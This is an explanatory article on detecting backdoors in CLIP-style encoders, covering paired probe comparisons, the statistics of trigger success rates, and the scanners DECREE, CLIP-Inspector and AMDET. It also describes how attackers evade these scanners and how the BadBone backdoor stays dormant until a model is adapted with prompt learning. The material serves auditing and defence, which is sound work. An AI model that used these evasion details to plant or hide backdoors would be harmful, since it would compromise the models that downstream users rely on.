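A researcher who planted a backdoor or an auditor checking for a published attack knows the trigger. Either can measure the backdoor directly by fitting one probe to the suspect encoder and another to a clean reference encoder, then testing both on the same photographs with and without the trigger. A user who doesn't know the trigger has to search for one first, which takes different tools and gives less certain answers.

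### One protocol, two probes

The clean reference should have had the same further training as the suspect. *Beyond Native Success* uses OpenAI's released weights as the reference, and these had no such training. A researcher can make a better reference by fine-tuning a second copy of the original encoder in the same way, on the same images, without triggers or false captions. A user who has downloaded a checkpoint usually can't do that, and has to compare it with the original release or with other public encoders of the same architecture. If the publisher describes the file as an exact copy of a known release, the user can check this without a probe by comparing the two files' checksums.

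Each encoder needs its own probe, because fine-tuning can rotate or rescale the features without changing the information in them. The two probes should otherwise use the same labelled training images, layer, standardisation (if any) and procedure for choosing λ. The values of λ may differ with the scale of the features. The tester should choose both values on clean validation images, since choosing them on triggered images would amount to tuning the attack success rate.

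The trigger also has to survive preprocessing. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, for example, resize their larger photographs to 256 by 256 pixels and keep the central 224 by 224. This crop removes 16 pixels from every edge, so it would cut out a 16-pixel patch pasted into the corner beforehand. Both encoders would then seem immune to the trigger.

The comparison produces four numbers. Suppose the test set is that of CIFAR-10, with 10,000 images in ten equal classes, and the target class is "airplane". The results here are invented:

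| | Clean reference encoder | Suspect encoder |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean accuracy (10,000 images) | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| Triggered images of other classes assigned to "airplane" (9,000 images) | 0.2% | 0.9% |

The trigger probably has a small effect on the suspect encoder. The suspect's 0.9%, which would look harmless without a clean encoder for comparison, amounts to 81 images, compared with 18 for the clean encoder.

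If the target class isn't among the probe's labels, the tester can't compute the second row. A reasonable substitute is the share of photographs whose predicted label changes when the tester adds the trigger, again for both encoders.

### Why the clean encoder's rate matters

The clean encoder's rate is how often the patch misleads an untampered encoder. Subtracting it from the suspect encoder's rate leaves the part that tampering may have caused.

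On CIFAR-10, a count that includes the target class gives a rate of about 10% even with a harmless trigger, which can hide a weak backdoor. If both probes in the invented example also recognise 976 of the 1,000 triggered aeroplanes, the rates become 9.94% for the clean encoder and 10.57% for the suspect. The difference is still 63 images, but a reader may put both rates down to chance because they are near 10%. It is better to leave out the target class, or at least to report its count separately.

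A control patch can help distinguish a backdoor from general fragility. The tester replaces the trigger with a patch that has the same size and position but a different pattern. If the probe on the suspect encoder labels 40% of images "airplane" with the known trigger and 1% with the control, the encoder is responding to the trigger's pattern. If both patches give 40%, the encoder and its probe may handle partly covered images badly.

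### How many test images are enough

For a proportion p measured on n independent test images, the approximate 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 97.6% on 10,000 images, the margin of error is 0.3 percentage points. For the difference between two such independent estimates, the squared margins add, giving a margin of about 0.4 points. The example accuracies of 97.6% and 97.3% differ by less than that, so they are too close to separate this way. The two trigger rates differ by 0.7 points, with a margin of about 0.2, so that difference is much harder to attribute to chance.

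The formula is unreliable when no attacks succeed, because it then gives a margin of zero however few images were tested. The earlier tests of RoCLIP reported no successes on 300 triggered images. If the true rate were 1%, a tester would still see no successes in 300 trials about 5% of the time, because 0.99<sup>300</sup> is 0.049. The result is therefore compatible with a rate of nearly 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the rate after n trials without a success is 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 triggered images with no successes.

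Each of these trials should use a different photograph. Pasting the trigger into 100 positions on each of three photographs gives 300 images but little evidence about the trigger's effect on a fourth photograph.

With a large test set, even very low success rates can be informative. In the earlier ImageNet tests on OpenAI's CLIP, the BadNets patch succeeded 0.18% of the time against the probe, while three other older attacks with the same target succeeded 0.01% or 0.02% of the time. If those tests used all 50,000 validation images, the BadNets patch succeeded on about 90 images and the others on 5 to 10 each. Sampling error can't explain that difference. Either the backdoor had a slight effect on the probe, or the patch makes a "banana" prediction slightly more likely with any encoder. Telling these apart requires the clean encoder's rate with the same patch, which is missing.

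### Comparing the same photographs

The margin of 0.4 points treats the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of images. Since both probes classify the same photographs, the tester can do better by looking only at those on which one probe is right and the other wrong. Let b be the number that only the clean encoder's probe classifies correctly, and c the number that only the suspect's probe does. The difference in accuracy and its margin are then approximately

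$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

In the example, the clean encoder's probe is right on 30 more images than the suspect's, a difference of 0.30 points. If b is 40 and c is 10, the margin is 0.14 points, so the difference is probably real. If b is 215 and c is 185, the margin is 0.39 points and the result is inconclusive. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses the same two counts.

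The same method works for triggered photographs, with b and c counting the photographs that only one of the two probes assigns to the target class. The tester has to keep both probes' predictions for every photograph, because two published percentages are not enough to calculate b and c.

A real difference in accuracy isn't evidence of a backdoor, because harmless fine-tuning can also change accuracy. A larger test set makes the difference easier to detect but doesn't identify its cause.

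### Training runs and target classes

These margins describe one pair of encoders, which is enough for an auditor judging a single checkpoint, but a researcher who wants to measure how well an attack or a defence works in general has to train several encoders. If an attack succeeds in three runs out of three, its true success rate could still be as low as 37%, since an attack with that rate would succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time (0.37<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.05). With 32 successes in 32 runs, the corresponding limit is 91%.

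*Beyond Native Success* repeats its main classification tests with three random seeds, and clean accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.02 to 0.10 points. All the runs used the same test images, so this spread doesn't include the sampling error of 0.3 points. It also doesn't cover every difference in how the encoders were made. The BadCLIP checkpoint in the main comparison had a clean accuracy of 97.06%, while the three repeated runs averaged 97.81% with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the 97.06% result can't be one of the three. Something else about the training or testing must have changed, and it had a larger effect than the seed.

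An auditor can't retrain the suspect but can collect several clean references. If the auditor compares the suspect with 19 clean encoders that had comparable training, a clean suspect would have the highest trigger rate by chance one time in 20. The auditor also learns how much clean encoders differ from one another, which a single reference can't show.

Testing several target classes is just as necessary for claims about an attack. In the earlier experiments with encoders trained on images alone, the same method succeeded 6% of the time when the target was "vacuum cleaner" and 74% when it was "gas mask". All the CIFAR-10 attacks in *Beyond Native Success* target "airplane", so their variation across seeds does not show how well they would work with another class. A study should report each target separately, because an average of 40% could come from five moderate success rates or from two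 near 100% and three near zero.

An auditor who knows the trigger but not the target class can test whether any class gains predictions when the trigger is added, but has to account for the number of classes. With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance level, about 50 harmless classes would look suspicious by chance. Dividing the level by the number of classes, to 0.005% for each, keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5%.

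### Searching for an unknown trigger

Without the trigger, an evaluator can't compare the two encoders on triggered images, so most scanners try to reconstruct it. They start with a random pattern, add it to many images, and adjust it step by step until it changes the model's output as a trigger would.

A search for a backdoor trigger can also succeed on a clean model. In a test in the supplement to *CLIP-Inspector*, the older scanner Neural Cleanse found a pattern that made a CLIP model without a backdoor assign 99.64% of images to a chosen class. A scanner therefore has to check whether the pattern was unusually easy to find or unusually small.

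DECREE searches for the smallest pattern that makes an image encoder's embeddings of different images nearly identical, and flags the encoder if that pattern covers less than a tenth of the image. It needs the encoder's weights and some unlabelled images (1,000 in the main tests, though 50 gave similar results on one kind of encoder), but no class names, text encoder or probe. In one CLIP example, the pattern covered 16.7% of the image for a clean encoder and 5.4% for a poisoned one. The difference was clear even though the search didn't recover the exact trigger, a patch covering only about 1% of the image.

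DECREE's developers tested it on 111 clean encoders and 333 poisoned ones, including 72 poisoned encoders based on CLIP. In a random pair of one clean and one poisoned encoder, the poisoned one had the smaller pattern 99.8% of the time. However, the test included only strong backdoors. Encoders poisoned by BadEncoder's method had to reach an attack success rate above 99%, and those poisoned through captions had to exceed a minimum backdoor z-score. The detection rate for weaker backdoors could be much lower.

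An attacker can also make triggered images less alike, which weakens the signal that DECREE depends on. The developers tried this on small encoders trained on CIFAR-10, with ten encoders per row:

| Pressure to keep triggered images apart | Attack success rate | Size of the recovered pattern | Flagged at the 10% threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | 99.73% | 5.6% | Yes |
| Weak | 93.60% | 8.4% | Yes |
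| Medium | 69.90% | 14.0% | No |
| Strong | 31.00% | 27.6% | No |

Avoiding detection lowers the attacker's success rate considerably, as DECREE's developers conclude, but a trigger that works on seven images out of ten would still be a serious problem for a surveyor. DECREE also failed to detect CTRL, whose faint pattern covers the whole image, and SSL-Backdoor, which succeeded less than 10% of the time in that test.

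DECREE is useful to someone who plans to fit a probe because it examines only the image encoder. But an alarm doesn't show which labels, if any, the trigger would affect. To find out, the tester can paste the recovered pattern onto test photographs and run the four-number comparison with it. The tester should also repeat the search on the clean encoder and include that pattern, since using only a pattern optimised for the suspect encoder would bias the comparison.

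### CLIP-Inspector

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) searches for a separate pattern for each class. It is designed for prompt-tuned CLIP models such as those in the prompt BadCLIP attack, where the backdoor is in the small network that generates part of the prompt, so scanning the encoders can't find it.

For each candidate class, the method looks for a faint pattern, at most 4 steps on the 255-step colour scale, that raises the class's score above its strongest competitor's. The search makes one pass through 1,000 unlabelled images, none of which belong to the candidate classes. It then records how often the pattern succeeds on other images and how low the average loss was during the search. With z for the number of standard deviations above the average over all classes, the anomaly score of class c is

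$$S(c)=z_{\text{success}}(c)-z_{\text{loss}}(c)$$

A backdoor's target class should have a high success rate and a low loss. The method standardises these scores again and flags the model if the highest is at least 2.

Jindal and colleagues tested 50 prompt-tuned models, one clean and four poisoned for each of ten datasets. The method classified 47 correctly, or 94%, but with so few models the 95% interval runs from about 84% to 98%. It missed two poisoned models, one for textures and one for satellite photographs, and flagged a clean model for aircraft types. Jindal and colleagues attribute these errors to classes that are hard to tell apart. The class-by-class results also imply that the method flagged another poisoned satellite model but identified the wrong target.

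With one false alarm among ten clean models, the true false alarm rate could be below 1% or above 40%. The threshold of 2 also seems low for 50 classes. If the class scores followed a normal distribution, the highest would exceed 2 in about two out of three clean models. A second condition, which appears only in the supplement, probably prevents these false alarms by ignoring patterns that succeed less than half the time.

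To test the scanner against an attacker who knows about it, Jindal and colleagues trained ten models to respond to the exact trigger but not to similar patterns. They report finding the backdoor in eight, having excluded one because its pattern succeeded only 30.96% of the time. But they counted another model as detected when its rate was 31.54%. Excluding both leaves seven out of ten.

The recovered patterns seem to have effects similar to those of the real triggers. When Jindal and colleagues retrained poisoned models on correctly labelled images with the recovered pattern, average attack success fell from 84.4% to 6.1%. The rate was 52.7% after retraining with random noise, 47.0% with a pattern recovered for the wrong class, and 64.6% with clean images alone.

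Most of this evidence concerns prompt-tuned models, whereas a probe could inherit backdoors in the image encoder itself. The supplement reports three models with such backdoors, each with a different trigger. The method detected all three, with anomaly scores from 4.38 to 6.15. This is encouraging, but three models are too few to establish a detection rate.

The search uses only a score for each class, so a surveyor could in principle run it on a probe's scores instead of CLIP's text-based ones to look for backdoors that affect the probe itself. Jindal and colleagues didn't test this, and it would fail for a survey with three species. The highest of three numbers can be at most about 1.4 standard deviations above their average, so the score could never reach 2. The surveyor would have to add classes to the probe or compare the results with those for clean encoders.

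The candidate list also has to contain the target. Jindal and colleagues scanned up to 50 classes per model and made sure the target was among them. A scan of 50 classes took less than an hour on one high-end graphics processor, so scanning all 1,000 ImageNet classes might take most of a day. Using fewer images is a poor way to save time, because the average success rate of the recovered patterns fell from 95% with 1,000 images to 60% with 100.

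### Scanning the text encoder

A clean image encoder can come with a poisoned text encoder. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present AMDET, a scanner for that case, in *Assimilation Matters*. They noticed that when a sentence contains a text trigger, a poisoned text encoder gives all the sentence's tokens (words or pieces of words) similar embeddings, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8.

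AMDET looks for an artificial token that has this effect. It inserts the token's vector at the start of 4,000 ordinary prompts and adjusts it until the tokens in each prompt become alike and the prompt's embedding moves away from the original. The embedding must also move away from the one an "anchor" model produces for the same input. The anchor is an official or earlier version of the model, which the tester must assume is clean. The tester needs the weights of both models but doesn't have to know the trigger, the target or the later task.

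Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's CLIP text encoder also has such vectors, although nobody is known to have planted them. To tell these natural backdoors from planted ones, AMDET measures how the loss changes around the vector it finds. In poisoned models, the loss tends to form a smooth bowl there, while in clean models the surface is more irregular.

The test of AMDET covered 1,800 poisoned and 1,800 clean models. On average, it detected 88.89% of the poisoned ones, and 91.87% of its alarms were correct. On SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, it raised no false alarms but missed about a fifth of the backdoors. On CLIP with one of the two kinds of attack, it detected 275 of 300 poisoned models, and the reported precision implies about 40 false alarms on 300 clean ones, or 13%. The figures from a smaller experiment on AMDET's settings imply a false alarm rate of about 31%, assuming equal numbers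 of clean and poisoned models.

False alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 downloaded models are poisoned, and a scanner detects 92% of those and wrongly flags 13% of the rest. It would raise about nine correct alarms and 129 false ones, so about one flagged model in 15 would have a backdoor. Half of the models in the AMDET test were poisoned, which makes the scanner's alarms look far more reliable than they would be in such a collection.

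AMDET can't clear an encoder for use with an image probe, because it never examines the image encoder.

### Checking images one at a time

DECREE, CLIP-Inspector and AMDET all need the model's weights. A user who can only send images to an encoder and receive embeddings could screen the images instead. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's defence, CLIPGuard, covers one part of an image at a time and measures how far the embedding moves. A small area with an unusually large effect may contain a trigger. CLIPGuard looks for the object there and paints over it if removing it also changes how well the image matches the predicted text.

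Across four older attacks on STL-10, CLIPGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 98.41% to 3.22% and clean accuracy from 90.04% to 83.95%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe both a zero-shot test and a linear probe, but report only one set of results without saying which classifier they used. CLIPGuard also doesn't determine whether the encoder is backdoored. Testing an image without a trigger doesn't show how the encoder would treat one with a trigger.

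### A backdoor that waits for another use

A comparison can be correct for one use of a model and still miss a backdoor that appears in another. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with visual prompt learning, which adapts a frozen image model to a new task. The user trains a border of pixels that surrounds every input image, and some of the model's existing output classes serve as the new labels. In this way, a model trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes can sort images into the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

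BadBone's backdoor activates only when an image has both the trigger and a learned border, which the user trains on clean data without interference from the attacker. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, the trigger alone succeeded 0.10% of the time in one test, the same as on a clean model. That would be the chance level for the 1,000 ImageNet classes if the count included the target class. After prompt learning, the trigger succeeded close to 99% of the time. Yang and colleagues report 98.66% for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

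An auditor who knew the exact trigger and ran the paired comparison on the original task would have found no difference between the two models. Help Net Security reports that two scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, rated all six poisoned models as clean. A third, MNTD, detected the larger models with high probability but missed most of the smaller ones.

The attack requires the attacker to have images similar to the user's, and the user to choose prompt learning and follow the recommended assignment of old classes to new labels. In one case where the attacker's images were too different, the trigger still worked, but the adapted model was nearly useless on ordinary images, which the user would notice. Help Net Security reports that researchers have no record of the attack outside the laboratory.

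BadBone's published success rates apply to models adapted with a learned border, so they don't show what would happen with a linear probe. The backdoor may stay inactive with a probe. A surveyor could then use the model safely and pass it on with a good test report, but a colleague who adapts it with a border could be exposed to the backdoor.

To test for this kind of backdoor, an auditor has to vary the border as well as the trigger. The auditor runs four versions of each photograph through the suspect model and the clean reference: unaltered, with the trigger, with the border, and with both. Each model needs its own border, trained on the same images, for the same reason that each encoder needs its own probe. For BadBone, the two models would differ greatly only on the version with both. The auditor would also have to repeat the comparison for each new task, because a border trained on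 traffic signs may not activate a backdoor that the attacker prepared for animals.
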